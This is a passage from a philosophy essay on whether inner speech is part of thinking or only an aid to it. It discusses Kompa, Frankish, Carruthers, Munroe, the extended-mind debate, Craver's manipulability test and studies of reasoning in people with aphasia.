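1. Having a thought either engages the speech production system as far as a lexical concept and its lemma, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, it is inner speaking by her definition.
3. If it doesn't, the thought has no syntax and uses no lexical concepts, because the speech system is where the mind processes these.
4. So every thought either is inner speaking or has no syntax and uses no lexical concepts.

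Kompa points out that someone can resist the conclusion by requiring inner speech to have a sound, or by holding that Mentalese has a syntax and meanings of its own. A defender of Mentalese will certainly do the second, since he denies that every thought with syntax uses the speech system. Kompa argues that his hypothesis has lost much of its support, though she says she isn't trying to refute him. Children can learn a good deal of language from statistical patterns in what they hear, and nobody has given a plausible account of how Mentalese could have evolved in other animals.

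She also cites evidence that inner speech activates many of the same brain areas as speaking aloud. This is a good reason to think the voice people notice comes from the speech system, but it doesn't show that the system is also at work when someone has a thought without noticing any words.

The conclusion depends on the definition of "inner speech". But even if the term means only the voice, Kompa has still argued that grammatically structured thoughts use part of the machinery of speech, which might be true even of people who never hear a voice. That would count against Mentalese. It would not make the voice a form of thinking, because the thought would be complete at the lemma and the sound would be optional. One could in principle test Kompa's claim by checking whether a German speaker who silently thinks about a bridge, without any words coming to mind, has retrieved the feminine gender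 of *Brücke*. If not, there would be little reason to call the thought German.

Kompa's other argument doesn't depend on the broad definition. Following Vygotsky, she holds that children first learn to argue, question one another and solve problems together in a natural language, and later do the same things silently. When people deliberate, they often seem to be arguing with or interviewing themselves. She asks why they would switch to another language to think silently, since they would then have to translate in both directions, which would take effort and might lose some of the meaning.

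A defender of Mentalese can answer that nobody switches, because people already translate between English and Mentalese in ordinary conversation and continue to do so when they talk to themselves. The argument is therefore convincing only to someone who already doubts that conversation involves such translation.

Kompa adds that putting something into words makes it definite enough to affirm, deny or use as a premise. This is often true, though "Jane's cup is full" shows that a thought can also be more definite than the words for it. She accepts that other mental processes lead up to an inner sentence, and suggests that images, feelings or an earlier inner sentence might trigger it. She admits that nobody has yet explained how that happens without a prior thought, but fairly replies that anyone who thinks a Mentalese sentence comes first must also explain where that sentence came from.

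### Sound and meaning in one episode

If the "so 378" that someone seems to hear is itself her judgement, it must be about a number. But it also seems to represent a sound. It is hard to explain how one mental state could represent both, and philosophers call this difficulty the binding problem.

Langland-Hassan pointed out in 2014 that only convention connects the sound of "dog" with dogs. If we tell mental states apart by what they represent, a state that represents the sound seems to be different from one that represents the animal. He suggested that an ordinary episode of inner speech probably consists of two or more states occurring at about the same time, and that we have good reason to reserve the name "inner speech" for the one that represents the sound. On that account, the inner voice can't be a judgement about 378, because it represents the sound of the words and not the number.

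José Luis Bermúdez avoids the problem by denying that inner speech represents sounds. When someone says "dog" aloud, the word has a sound but stands only for the animal. Bermúdez thinks an inner word likewise has an auditory quality without representing a sound. Langland-Hassan points out that people use inner speech to check whether differently spelled words rhyme, and he takes this to show that they represent the sounds. Bermúdez replies that an episode of inner speech can help someone judge rhymes without representing sounds.

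Most defenders of a single state accept that it represents both an inner utterance and its meaning. One state can evidently represent several properties, as when someone sees that a thing is red and square. Carruthers extends this idea to inner speech with his event file, which represents an utterance together with the meaning that the comprehension system finds in it. Frankish's account is similar. Munroe proposes that a single state represents an utterance as having a sound, a meaning and a likelihood of being true.

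Both proposals explain how sound and meaning could belong together, but they make the resulting state a thought about an *utterance*. Someone can recognise that a German sentence means that dogs are mammals without judging anything about dogs. If they also represent the sentence as almost certainly true, which is Munroe's third property, they have come very close to judging that dogs are mammals. Whether they have done so depends on whether they now reason and act as they would if they had judged it.

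Gauker (2026), in *Symposium on Inner Speech*, now holds that inner speech is a product of the imagination, not a kind of speech. People use the same imagination to work out which armhole of a coat to put an arm through. Inner speech represents an act of speech that never takes place, and through it whatever that speech would have been about. He compares this with a sound recording, which represents both a voice and what the speaker was talking about. Computer-generated speech does the same, though nobody ever spoke the words. In a comment on Gregory's introduction to another symposium, Gauker writes that he can't see why anyone thinks such double representation is impossible.

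The recording shows that it is possible. But a recording of the news informs only a listener who understands the language. If something in the mind must also understand an inner sentence, a critic will say that the understanding is the real thought. Gauker would presumably answer that the imagination puts sentences together by the same methods as speech does, so one can lead to the next without anyone interpreting them. In his new account, he says inner speech "may serve as the medium" for a distinctive kind of thought, a more cautious claim than that it is the medium of all conceptual thought.

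A related dispute is whether an imagined word can also be a real one. Gregory asks whether someone who silently says "I think, therefore I am" has said anything true. If she has only imagined the sound of the sentence, her imagining may be accurate or inaccurate, but she hasn't produced anything that can be true or false.

One could reply that something can both depict a word and contain it, as a photograph of the Hollywood sign does. Langland-Hassan objects in *Are there Words in My Head?* that a photograph taken from directly above the sign would depict the word without containing it, because it would show only nine bars instead of the shapes of the letters. Inner speech is silent, so it similarly lacks the sounds that make a spoken word the word it is. It might still have a structure that corresponds to those sounds, but that wouldn't be enough to make it a word, just as the height of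 the mercury in a thermometer corresponds to a temperature without being one. Langland-Hassan leaves open whether an inner episode could count as a word because of how the person uses it.

This matters more for the claim that people literally think in English than for the constitutive view, which requires the inner episode to be a judgement but doesn't require it to be a word.

### Decisions and commitments

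Frankish argues for the constitutive view mostly by describing what inner sentences do. In his example, colleagues have invited him to a party, and he silently asks himself whether he wants to go. Automatic processes, such as remembering earlier parties, produce the answer that Henry will probably be there. He says this to himself, which raises the question of whether he wants to meet Henry. More automatic processing suggests that Henry will want to talk about the budget cuts. Frankish concludes, "I can't face that; I won't go."

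Frankish counts the words as part of the thinking because the decision depends on them, but a decision about a date can depend just as much on a calendar. He has another argument, which applies to the statements in the dialogue:

1. When people tell others what they will do, or how things are, they commit themselves to acting and reasoning accordingly.
2. Inner speech is an internalised version of such speech.
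3. So someone who silently says "I will go to the gym today" commits herself to going.
4. Her commitment is a conscious mental attitude in its own right, and doesn't merely express a decision or belief she already had.

By the same reasoning, when Frankish says to himself that Henry will probably be there, he commits himself to treating this as true while he decides. The sentence then works much like a premise. *Inner Speech and Metacognition* also defends a commitment-based approach to inner speech.

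It isn't clear that you can make a commitment in inner speech. If you tell a friend you'll meet her at the gym, she can complain when you don't turn up, and only she can let you off. But you can release yourself from a silent commitment whenever you like. On John Searle's analysis, asserting something involves vouching for it to a listener who may not already know it, which is similarly hard to do in inner speech. Sam Wilkinson avoids this problem by treating an inner assertion simply as an utterance that expresses a belief. Frankish can't use that solution, because it requires a prior belief, which the inner sentence was supposed to make unnecessary.

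Committing oneself to a claim is also somewhat different from judging it true. A barrister may reason on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Frankish could add that the commitment must hold for all purposes, in private as well as in court. The inner statement would then be much closer to a judgement.

### Whether an inner sentence can settle anything

In 1998 Carruthers thought that an inner sentence could be a thought, and Kompa quotes the test he proposed. Suppose someone imagines the sentence "The world is getting warmer", and this, together with her other beliefs and desires, leads her to intend to walk to work. The sentence counts as a thought if it has this effect without the help of another event with the same or similar content. Carruthers later argued that inner sentences don't do what decisions and judgements do.

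Vierkant (2015), in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?*, notes that philosophers commonly take forming an intention to require settling a question about what to do. Carruthers used this assumption in 2007 to argue that people never consciously form an intention, even when they announce it to themselves. Applied to the gym, the argument is:

1. A decision to go settles whether to go. The person may still have to work out how to get there, but not whether she is going.
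2. Silently saying "I will go to the gym today" gets her there only with the help of further unconscious states, such as a belief that she has decided to go and a desire to do what she decides.
3. So the sentence doesn't itself settle whether she goes.
4. So the sentence isn't her decision.

The same goes for judgements. Once someone has judged that Henry will be at the party, he should be able to use this as a premise straight away. But if he merely says it to himself, he must also understand the sentence and accept it, and he does both unconsciously. Carruthers isn't claiming that inner speech has no influence. On Oxford University Press's blog, he places it in working memory, whose contents many faculties can use at once to draw inferences and guide reasoning. His objection is that the sentence works only by giving those faculties evidence of what the person has decided. (This is closely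 related to his view that people have to interpret themselves to find out what they think.)

Frankish's best answer depends on separating two levels of mind. In a presentation of Frankish's work, Strasser explains that Frankish takes the slow, reflective mind to be virtual, something people create through habits learned from their culture rather than a separate system in the brain. On this view, we should expect an inner decision to work through unconscious beliefs and desires, because the reflective mind is made of them. The beliefs and desires that Carruthers mentions would be part of the decision, not a second stage of deliberation after it.

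When an umpire calls a player out, the call has its effect only because the players understand it and want to carry on with the game, but it still settles whether the player is out. Carruthers therefore can't disqualify an inner sentence as a judgement simply because it relies on other mental states.

However, the players don't normally weigh up whether to accept the call, whereas someone who tells herself that she will go to the gym may unconsciously weigh her wish to keep her word against her wish to stay on the sofa. While she is still weighing them, she hasn't decided whether to go, whatever she has said. If she reliably does what she tells herself to do, Frankish has a good case for saying that she decided by saying the sentence. If she says it every Monday and seldom goes, it was at most an attempt at a decision. Frankish's answer therefore works for some people on some occasions. Even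 then, the decision consists of the sentence together with the standing desire that leads the person to act on it, and only the sentence is conscious.

### When an inner sentence feels right

Munroe's *Thinking through talking to yourself* relies on confidence instead of commitment. In psychology, metacognition covers the processes by which people monitor and control their own thinking, for instance by sensing that an answer needs checking. Munroe draws on a model by the psychologists Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson, in which a "feeling of rightness" tells the monitoring system whether to accept an answer or keep working. *Thinking through talking to yourself* can be set out like this:

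1. An inner episode functions as a judgement if it does what judgements do, such as ending an inquiry, serving as a premise or causing action.
2. What an episode in working memory does is not fixed in advance. It depends on how the person's mind is monitoring and controlling her thinking at the time.
3. When she experiences an inner utterance with more certainty than her threshold for accepting a claim, it ends her inquiry and guides what she does.
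4. At such times, the utterance is her judgement.

In the sum, the person says "378" to herself, it feels right, and she stops calculating and answers "yes". If it had felt doubtful, the same word would have been only a suggestion, and she would have checked it. The threshold for accepting an answer can also vary. Someone guessing the total on a restaurant bill may accept a figure that she would check twice on a tax return, even if she felt equally sure of it both times. This account explains better than Frankish's theory why an actor's lines aren't judgements. They can come to him fluently without settling for him whether it rained last night.

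The model also gives Munroe a reply to Carruthers. The monitoring is mostly unconscious, and the sentence would not settle the question without it, but on this model a wordless thought needs monitoring too. A soroban user who pictures the final row of beads must also find it convincing before she announces the total. If relying on such a process prevented an episode from being a judgement, then images could not be judgements any more than words could, and perhaps neither could Mentalese sentences.

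An inner sentence can depend on a signal that an answer feels right and still pass Carruthers's 1998 test, because the signal doesn't have the content that 27 × 14 is 378. But in Carruthers's current theory, the comprehension system represents the meaning of "so 378" in Mentalese. If the mind uses that Mentalese sentence to carry on with the problem, the English words fail the test, because a different event with the same content is moving the reasoning forward. Munroe rejects this kind of Mentalese and thinks that natural language can do its job. His reply therefore succeeds against the complaint that inner speech needs unconscious help, but not yet against someone who thinks that the help consists of translation.

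The feeling of rightness might also be a response to something other than the words. Perhaps the person first reached 378 unconsciously, and her confidence in that result spread to the word when it came. Munroe's account requires the monitoring to respond to the utterance itself. Frankfort's thesis that saying the sentence can be the act of deciding would fit well with Munroe's account, but it doesn't show that the monitoring works that way.

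When people repeat a sentence to themselves, the words themselves may well produce the confidence. In the 2026 symposium, Kompa describes how people adopt assumptions from their social group without being given reasons, repeat them in inner speech, and may come to believe them. She cites the "truth effect", which Lynn Hasher and colleagues reported in 1977, in which people tend to believe a statement more after hearing it repeatedly. If silent repetition has the same effect, saying a sentence to oneself can help to make it feel right, and on Munroe's account it can eventually function as a judgement.

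But it would be a judgement without reasoning behind it. Munroe holds that people can reason consciously by producing a series of inner utterances, some of which serve as premises and one as the conclusion. The series isn't reasoning just because each utterance feels right, since someone who did the sum yesterday might recite "270, and 108, so 378" from memory and be certain of every number.

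## What would show that words are part of reasoning and not just an aid to it?

Someone reciting a sum they worked out yesterday and someone working it out afresh may say the same words to themselves. If the words are part of the reasoning only in the second case, the difference must lie in what the words do. Psychologists and philosophers have described several ways that words help people think, but words can help someone reason without being steps in the reasoning.

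### How words help

Vygotsky thought inner speech starts as conversation. In the 1920s Jean Piaget had observed that young children often talk aloud to themselves, and he called this egocentric speech. Vygotsky argued that this is a stage between talking to other people and talking silently. Suppose a father doing a jigsaw with his daughter says "try the corners first". Later she says it aloud when she does a jigsaw alone, and some years after that she says it only in her head. Munroe notes that children use inner speech consistently only from the age of about six or seven, long after they learn to talk. According to Kompa, Vygotsky also thought that speech loses words as it turns inward, until "words die as they bring forth thought".

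Gregory has questioned Vygotsky's evidence for this history. If the history is roughly right, people talk to themselves for some of the same purposes as they talk to others, such as directing attention. In the Tower of London problem, for example, a person moves coloured disks between three pegs, one at a time, until they match a target arrangement. Munroe reports that people typically plan their moves in inner speech. But saying "red to the middle peg" could be how a person makes the plan or a reminder of a plan already made. We can't tell which from the origin of inner speech, just as we can't tell how an adult adds from the fact that she learned to do it on her fingers.

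Words also help people remember. In Baddeley's model of working memory, speech sounds are held in the phonological loop. They fade within about two seconds, but a person can refresh them for as long as she likes by reciting them. Baddeley found in 1966 that people who had just heard a short list had much more trouble recalling the words in order if they sounded alike, as "man", "cad" and "mat" do. Similar meanings, as in "big", "great" and "large", made much less difference. This is good evidence that people keep such lists mainly as sounds. But keeping words in memory this way, as someone does when she repeats a phone number on her way to the phone, isn't in itself reasoning.

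Andy Clark proposed in 1998 that sentences also let us examine our own thoughts. A thought put into words stays the same while a person asks whether it is true or what follows from it. As Bernués and Jorba (2025) explain in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, Bermúdez thinks this is correct but incomplete, because Clark shows only that people *do* examine their thoughts with the help of language, and Bermúdez wants to show that they couldn't do it without language. He argues that a person must hold two thoughts consciously in mind to evaluate whether one supports the other. She can't do this with sentences of Mentalese, since she isn't conscious of them. She also needs something that displays the logical structure of the thoughts, and he believes that only sentences of a natural language do this. He allows that these sentences could be written rather than spoken silently.

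Bernués and Jorba reply with studies of young children and of adults who couldn't use inner speech during the task. They also give an everyday example, in which a man sees from the street that the light is on in his flat, though his partner should be at school, teaching. He remembers a newspaper front page announcing a city holiday, then remembers her telling him that schools finish early on such days, and concludes that she is home. He needn't have put any of this into words. This is a good example of wordless reasoning, but it seems to miss Bermúdez's claim, because the man is thinking about the light and the holiday, not about whether one of his thoughts supports another.

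Their more serious objection is that by requiring words to reveal the structure of a thought, Bermúdez makes inner speech either superfluous or unlike the inner speech people actually have. A fragment such as "the meeting!" shows hardly any structure, and if the thinker can supply what is missing, she presumably knew it without the words.

Even if Bermúdez is right, the words might be what the person examines and not part of the examining. The person could need them just as a jeweller needs a diamond in order to value it, although the diamond is not part of the jeweller's reasoning.

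### Carrying the six

Suppose someone multiplies 29 by 7 in her head. Nine sevens are 63, so she keeps the 3 as the last digit and carries the 6. She silently repeats "six" while she works out that two sevens are 14, then adds the 6 to get 20. The answer is 203.

Munroe's working-memory argument, which came up earlier with the number 270, has four steps when we apply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version to this sum:

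1. She still needs the six after working out two sevens.
2. She keeps it by reciting "six" in the phonological loop.
3. The loop stores only the sound of the word.
4. She can't add a sound to 14, so she can't finish without interpreting the word.

The argument is appealing partly because it leads to a prediction. If people hold numbers in mind as sounds, someone trying to remember "fifteen" should sometimes recall "fifty", which sounds similar, and not only numbers close in value, such as fourteen or sixteen.

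The third premise is the easiest to doubt. In 2000 Baddeley added an "episodic buffer" to his model, a store that combines information from different sources. If this buffer can hold the number itself, the recited word may be only a backup. But if people need number symbols to think of any exact quantity above three or four, as Munroe believes, the buffer could hold exactly six only in symbols, such as words or imagined beads. Evidence about people who lack number words or can't use them can test his claim.

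The argument applies only to reasoning that requires storing an intermediate result. The man who remembers the rain and concludes that the streets are wet doesn't need to store one, so he may not need the loop.

The argument implies that when someone works out a sum like 29 × 7, her answer rests partly on information about a word, namely that "six" is the one she has been repeating. If she had used "nine" because a voice on television had put it in her head, her answer would have been badly founded, even if she did the rest well. This makes the word more than a convenience, but it also makes it look like a note she wrote to herself and then read. The word may therefore be evidence she reasons from rather than part of her reasoning, just as a letter is evidence for a detective even if he couldn't solve the case without it.

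### Notebooks, pencils and beads

Philosophers have argued for nearly thirty years about whether objects outside the head can be part of thinking, and most of the disagreement is about what it means for an object to be needed for thinking. The dispute began with *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). In one of its examples, someone playing the computer game Tetris has to fit falling shapes into gaps, and can rotate a shape in her imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a brain implant that performs the rotation as fast as the computer. If we would count the implant's work as part of her thinking, they see no good reason to exclude the computer's. In their other example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries, while other people would recall it from memory.

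Both examples rely on Clark and Chalmers's parity principle. Under this principle, something in the world is part of a cognitive process if it does a job that we would readily count as part of that process when done in the head.

Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* supports this picture with a story about the physicist Richard Feynman. When the historian Charles Weiner interviewed Feynman in 1973 and described his notes as a record of his day-to-day work, Feynman replied, "I actually did the work on the paper." In the transcript that Matuschak quotes in *Many eminent thinkers need a writing surface to think*, Weiner immediately agrees. In the version from James Gleick's biography of Feynman, which *Reading Notes* reproduces, Weiner objects that Feynman did the work in his head and that the paper only holds the record of it. Feynman answers that it isn't really a record, because "You have to work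 on paper, and this is the paper."

In either version, Feynman denies that he had the results first and then wrote them down. He was well placed to know this, so his denial is good evidence against the view that his notes only reported his thinking. But he could tell no better than anyone else whether the marks on the paper were part of that thinking. Someone can say "you have to work on paper" and still believe that paper is only an aid, even if an indispensable one.

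Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that Clark and his allies have overlooked this difference. In a chapter of Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), they joke that on Clark's view a pencil can think that 2 + 2 = 4, because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call it the coupling-constitution fallacy to infer that something is part of a process just because it interacts closely with that process. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room's temperature changes, which switches the air conditioning on and off. The strip and the room affect each other constantly, but the bending happens only in the strip.

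Clark replies that nobody claims the pencil thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does. This answers the joke, but he still has to explain which of the things that interact with a thinker belong to the system. Adams and Aizawa answer that cognitive processes involve representations whose meaning, unlike that of pencil marks, doesn't derive from convention. This would exclude Otto's notebook. It might also exclude inner speech, even though inner speech is in the head, because "six" means six only because English speakers use it that way.

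The parity principle doesn't settle the matter either. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* argues that someone could apply a rival, internalist parity principle to the same examples, and that we can't choose between the two principles without first deciding whether minds extend. Similarly, the silent "six" does much the same job as a "6" pencilled in the margin, so we should probably treat them alike, but we could count both as parts of the reasoning or neither.

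Munroe describes Kaori, who is multiplying 75 by 23 on a soroban (a Japanese abacus) and adds some of the partial products incorrectly. While she isn't looking, a gust of wind moves the beads to where they should have been. She does the rest correctly and gets the right answer, 1,725. Munroe thinks she isn't justified in believing it, because she didn't add properly. He says the same of Tetsuo, who imagines the beads and whose memory happens to shift them into the right place. Kaori was doing that part of the addition *by* moving the beads, with no second calculation in her head, so her mistake with the beads was a mistake in arithmetic. By contrast, someone using an electronic calculator presses the buttons, but the machine does the multiplying and she relies on the result it displays.

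This suggests asking whether a person exercises her own skill through the words or merely consults them. Repeating the "six" in 29 × 7 doesn't add or multiply anything, so by this standard the word is closer to a note than to the beads. In another of Munroe's examples, a child called Gustave adds 7 to 25 by starting at 25 and silently counting on, "twenty-six, twenty-seven", until he has said seven numbers and reached "thirty-two". Moving from each number word to the next is how he adds, rather than a way of storing a result he reached by other means. This is probably the clearest case so far of inner words serving as steps of reasoning, although Gustave must also keep track of how many he has said.

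Ralph Wedgwood objects to views like Munroe's on the grounds that the outside world can guide a person's thinking only through her mental states. Kaori's beads, for example, affect her next move because she sees them. This objection may work against counting the beads as part of her reasoning, but it doesn't apply to Gustave's words, which are already in his mind.

### Mutual manipulability

The philosopher Carl Craver has a more experimental way of telling the parts of a process from the things that merely influence it. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), he asks how neuroscientists decide that some activity in the brain is a component of, say, remembering a list of words. Roughly, he proposes that the activity is a component if:

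1. the thing that performs it is a part of the person who is remembering;
2. experimenters can change the remembering by changing the activity;
3. experimenters can change the activity by changing the remembering, for example by getting the person to start.

The last two conditions together are called mutual manipulability. Stopping someone's heart would stop her remembering words, but experimenters can't normally produce any specific change in her heart by asking her to remember some, so the heart is a background condition and not a component. A word that only reports a result has the opposite pattern, because calculating produces the word but changing the word doesn't affect the calculation.

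Gustave's counting seems to pass the mutual manipulability test. If an experimenter makes him skip "twenty-nine", his total will change, and if she gives him a sum, he will start to count. The silent "six" in 29 × 7 also passes, and so does a pencilled "6", unless we apply Craver's first condition and require the component to be inside the person. David Kaplan proposed in 2012 that the test could settle the dispute over extended minds, and it does exclude many things that merely affect thinking from outside. But a defender of the aid view can accept that people write notes as they reason and read them back, and still call the notes an aid.

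The third condition has a further problem. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter pointed out in 2016 that experimenters can't change a whole process without also changing some of its parts, so they can never intervene on the whole alone, as Craver seems to require. In practice, they might also produce the words without producing any reasoning. Someone who hears "twenty-nine times seven" may repeat it to herself whether or not she does the multiplication. To check, an experimenter could play the same recording to people whose only task is to say whether the speaker is a man or a woman. If inner words occur just as often in that group, they have little to do with the arithmetic.

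### Four tests

It is easier to see what an experiment shows if we keep apart several things that experimenters can do with words.

Experimenters can test this by keeping a person from using inner speech. As with 27 × 14, the report view gains support if she does 29 × 7 just as easily while repeating "the", unless she has switched to a method without words. If she fails, the experimenter can have her tap a rhythm instead, to check whether she was merely distracted. Failure alone doesn't decide between the aid view and the constitutive view, but what restores her performance may help. If she recovers as soon as she is allowed to write down the carried 6, the word was probably storing the number, as the aid view holds. Having "25" written down would help Gustave much less, because he also needs something to count with.

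Experimenters can alter the words instead. Suppose someone plays a recording of "nine" while she is repeating "six", and she answers 233, which is what she would get by carrying a nine. This is much better evidence than just any wrong answer, since almost any distraction can cause mistakes. Like the slip from 270 to 260, it counts against the pure report view without deciding between the other two. If she still answers 203, that slightly supports the report view, but she may have noticed the intrusion and gone back to the 63, in which case she could still have been using the word before it was altered.

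She might also answer 233 and then learn that someone had tampered with the word. If she treats the word like a smudged note and works out the six again, she was apparently using it as evidence of what she had calculated. This would favour the aid view only slightly, because people also abandon their judgements when they learn that something misled them.

A third test is whether the meaning of the words matters or only their presence. People might reason better while talking to themselves because the talking slows them down or keeps their attention on the problem. If so, "la, la, la" should work about as well as "nine sevens are sixty-three". If it does, the constitutive view is wrong about that episode, because a judgement that 9 × 7 is 63 has that content and "la" doesn't. The aid view easily explains the result. Researchers have tried something similar with language models by replacing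 a model's working with meaningless filler.

If only meaningful words help, experimenters can test whether their meaning or their sound matters by changing the wording but keeping the meaning. Someone who carries "half a dozen" instead of "six" should still get 203 if the meaning matters. Someone who relies on the rhyme "seven fours are twenty-eight" may get stuck if she has to begin "four groups of seven make", because she recalls the answer by its sound.

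A dependence on meaning counts against the pure report view but doesn't decide between the other two. Suppose taking away "six" stops her, "nine" gives 233, and "half a dozen" gives 203. A defender of the aid view can still say that she translates each word into Mentalese and does the adding there. Ruling this out would require evidence that no other state with the same content takes over from the word, which is the condition Carruthers set in 1998. None of these changes can provide that evidence by itself, because a person who translated quickly and accurately would behave the same way.

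Finally, we can ask how much of the process happens in words. The person doing 29 × 7 may say only "sixty-three, carry six, fourteen, twenty, two hundred and three". None of these words takes her from nine sevens to 63, which presumably comes straight from memory. This refutes the claim that the words she is aware of are the whole of her reasoning. It doesn't refute the constitutive view, which is only that some inner words are part of reasoning, and it fits the aid and report views equally well. The same gap exists in a language model, whose network has to compute something to produce each word.

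Finding every step of an argument in a person's words favours the constitutive view only if she needed those words to reach her answer and would have reached a different one if their content had been different. An actor can recite a complete argument without reasoning, and a mathematician may publish a complete proof of a theorem that she discovered by drawing pictures.

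## Can people reason without inner speech?

A mathematician who finds a proof by drawing pictures may still have been silently talking to herself while she drew. To find out whether people need inner speech to reason, researchers have tested patients who have lost most of their language, scanned people's brains during reasoning, kept people from silently talking to themselves, and studied people who say they have little or no inner speech.

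The results bear on whether any reasoning needs words. They also bear on the constitutive view, which claims that inner words are part of some reasoning *when they occur*. Someone could accept this view whether they think some reasoning needs words or none does.

### Reasoning after losing language

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men in their fifties with aphasia, an impairment of language caused by brain damage. The men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. They heard sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and one of the lion killing the man. They did no better than chance. When asked to name 60 pictures aloud, S.A. and S.O. named none and P.R. named one.

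Yet they could do arithmetic. Each man got 19 out of 20 subtractions right. S.A. got the same score in addition, multiplication and division. S.O., a former professor with advanced training in mathematics, got only 13 out of 20 multiplications and 11 out of 20 divisions right. All three could distinguish 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, though they couldn't tell from a sentence who had killed whom. They also solved most of a set of problems with brackets, such as 50 − [(4 + 7) × 4], where working from left to right gives the wrong answer.

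This is strong evidence that adults don't need the grammar of a natural language to calculate. They may not need number words either. S.A. could match a spoken number between 20 and 100 to the right digits only 46 per cent of the time, and S.O. could write the correct word for a quantity up to 20 only 14 per cent of the time. If they had been calculating in number words, they should have made many more mistakes.

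But the men read and wrote Arabic digits almost perfectly, so they still had an exact notation for numbers. Their results count against the claim that people always calculate in words, but not against Munroe's claim that people need some numeric code. In a 2004 study, Pierre Pica and colleagues found that the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has few number words, could compare and add large quantities approximately but did poorly at exact subtraction once the numbers went beyond four or five. This gives Munroe's claim some support, though most of the speakers had little schooling in arithmetic, which makes it harder to attribute their trouble with exact subtraction to language alone.

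Varley and colleagues also let the patients write down intermediate steps, so they didn't have to remember numbers like the 270 in 27 × 14. The study therefore doesn't show how well they would have managed with neither words nor a pencil. P.R. may have used words for some of the work. To say how many counters were in front of him, he counted up from one until he reached the right number, and he couldn't name zero.

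S.A., a retired police officer, could also reason about causes. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes a 2000 study in which Varley and Michael Siegal showed him a picture of an event, such as a car that had crashed into a tree. He had to pick out the likely cause by pointing to an alcoholic drink, a helicopter or an axe. He was good at this kind of task, and he scored at the 84th percentile on a standard test of arranging pictures into a sensible story. Another patient, M.R., scored at the 64th.

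Adams takes such results as evidence for Fodor's language of thought, Mentalese. They show that some thinking goes on without English, but not that it is in Mentalese. A person could instead work out why the car crashed by imagining a drunk driver.

Formal logic seems harder to do in images. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested S.A. again at age 78, along with G.S., a 50-year-old with similarly severe aphasia. The patients saw one list of numbers change into another, for example [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to find the rule. S.A. found 19 of the 25 rules he tried and G.S. found 39 of 40, which was within the normal range for people without brain damage. G.S. showed some of his answers by drawing diagrams. Both men also scored well above average for their age on a test of completing patterns of shapes.

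### Patients who reason poorly

Larger studies, however, seem to link aphasia with poorer reasoning. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, examined the records of 60 people who had had a left-hemisphere stroke. On a test of arranging pictures into a story, the 37 with aphasia averaged 35 per cent and the 23 without it averaged 61 per cent. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of damage. On another test, which only required spotting what was missing from a picture, the difference was not significant after the same adjustments.

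Baldo and colleagues conclude that aphasia is especially harmful to reasoning, but the two picture tests only weakly support this. Before the adjustments, the gap was 26 points on the story test and 20 on the other, which needed little reasoning. A slightly larger share of the aphasic patients scored in the clearly impaired range on this second test than on the story test.

Their results from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test are more impressive. In this test, people have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number from hearing "correct" or "incorrect", and the rule then changes without warning. Among 81 patients, those with aphasia completed 2.6 of the six stages on average, compared with 4.4 for the others. Patients who understood speech less well tended to complete fewer stages, with a correlation of 0.46, and nobody with the most severe comprehension problems completed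 more than one.

Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can easily damage both language areas and nearby areas that people use for reasoning. Controlling for the total amount of damage doesn't solve this problem, because the location of the damage matters too. One patient who reasons well without language is therefore better evidence about whether reasoning requires language than many patients who have lost both abilities.

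But the patients in the famous case studies may have kept much of their inner speech, according to Baldo and colleagues. These patients have mostly lost grammar but still understand many single words. S.A., for example, matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures in 2005. Baldo and colleagues say the best test would be people who can no longer produce or understand meaningful language at all, and in their own records such people do badly at reasoning.

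It is hard to tell how much inner speech someone with aphasia has from how well they talk. In one study that Baldo and colleagues cite, 82 per cent of participants with aphasia said they could hear words in their heads that they couldn't say aloud. Langland-Hassan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*. Their eleven participants correctly judged whether two words rhymed 87 per cent of the time when the experimenter said the words aloud, but only 54 per cent of the time when they had to name two pictures silently and compare the sounds.

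S.A. may therefore have had single inner words to help him. He is much less likely to have reasoned in inner sentences, given how little he could do with sentences of any kind. His case is good evidence that causal and logical reasoning don't need inner sentences, but weaker evidence that they don't need inner words.

Studies of whether people can work out what somebody else falsely believes have also had mixed results. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* describes P.H., who had very little grammar but solved the simpler false-belief problems almost perfectly. He did poorly on card sorting, however, so success at one sort of reasoning doesn't guarantee success at another. In 2025, *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* reported that 14 people with a progressive form of aphasia were worse than healthy people at following false beliefs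 in wordless videos. The best predictor of their scores was how well they could repeat complex sentences. But the disease gradually damages more than language, and their scores also depended on their ability to control attention and memory.

All these patients learned to reason before they lost their language. Baldo and colleagues also describe a deaf woman they call Chelsea, who had no real exposure to language until she got hearing aids at 32. She went on to learn many words but hardly any grammar. On a test using shapes, she solved every problem that only required continuing a visual pattern, but only 20 per cent of those that required working out how several shapes were related. Language may well help people acquire this ability, though Chelsea had also missed school. Her case also doesn't show that people who have acquired the ability use words whenever they reason this way.

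### What brain scans show

Martin Monti and colleagues scanned people's brains during two kinds of inference. According to Kean and colleagues, participants judged either whether a conclusion followed logically from a premise or whether two sentences agreed about who did what to whom. Some areas near the traditional language regions responded more to the sentence problems, and other areas more to the logical ones. But the sentence problems also engage areas that respond to any mental effort, so the comparison didn't cleanly separate language from reasoning.

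Kean and colleagues tried to avoid this by first finding the language areas in each participant. They had participants read sentences and then lists of made-up words, and took the areas that responded more to the sentences as the language network. They then measured how these areas responded during reasoning. They scanned 29 people in total, according to Dolan (2026) in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*.

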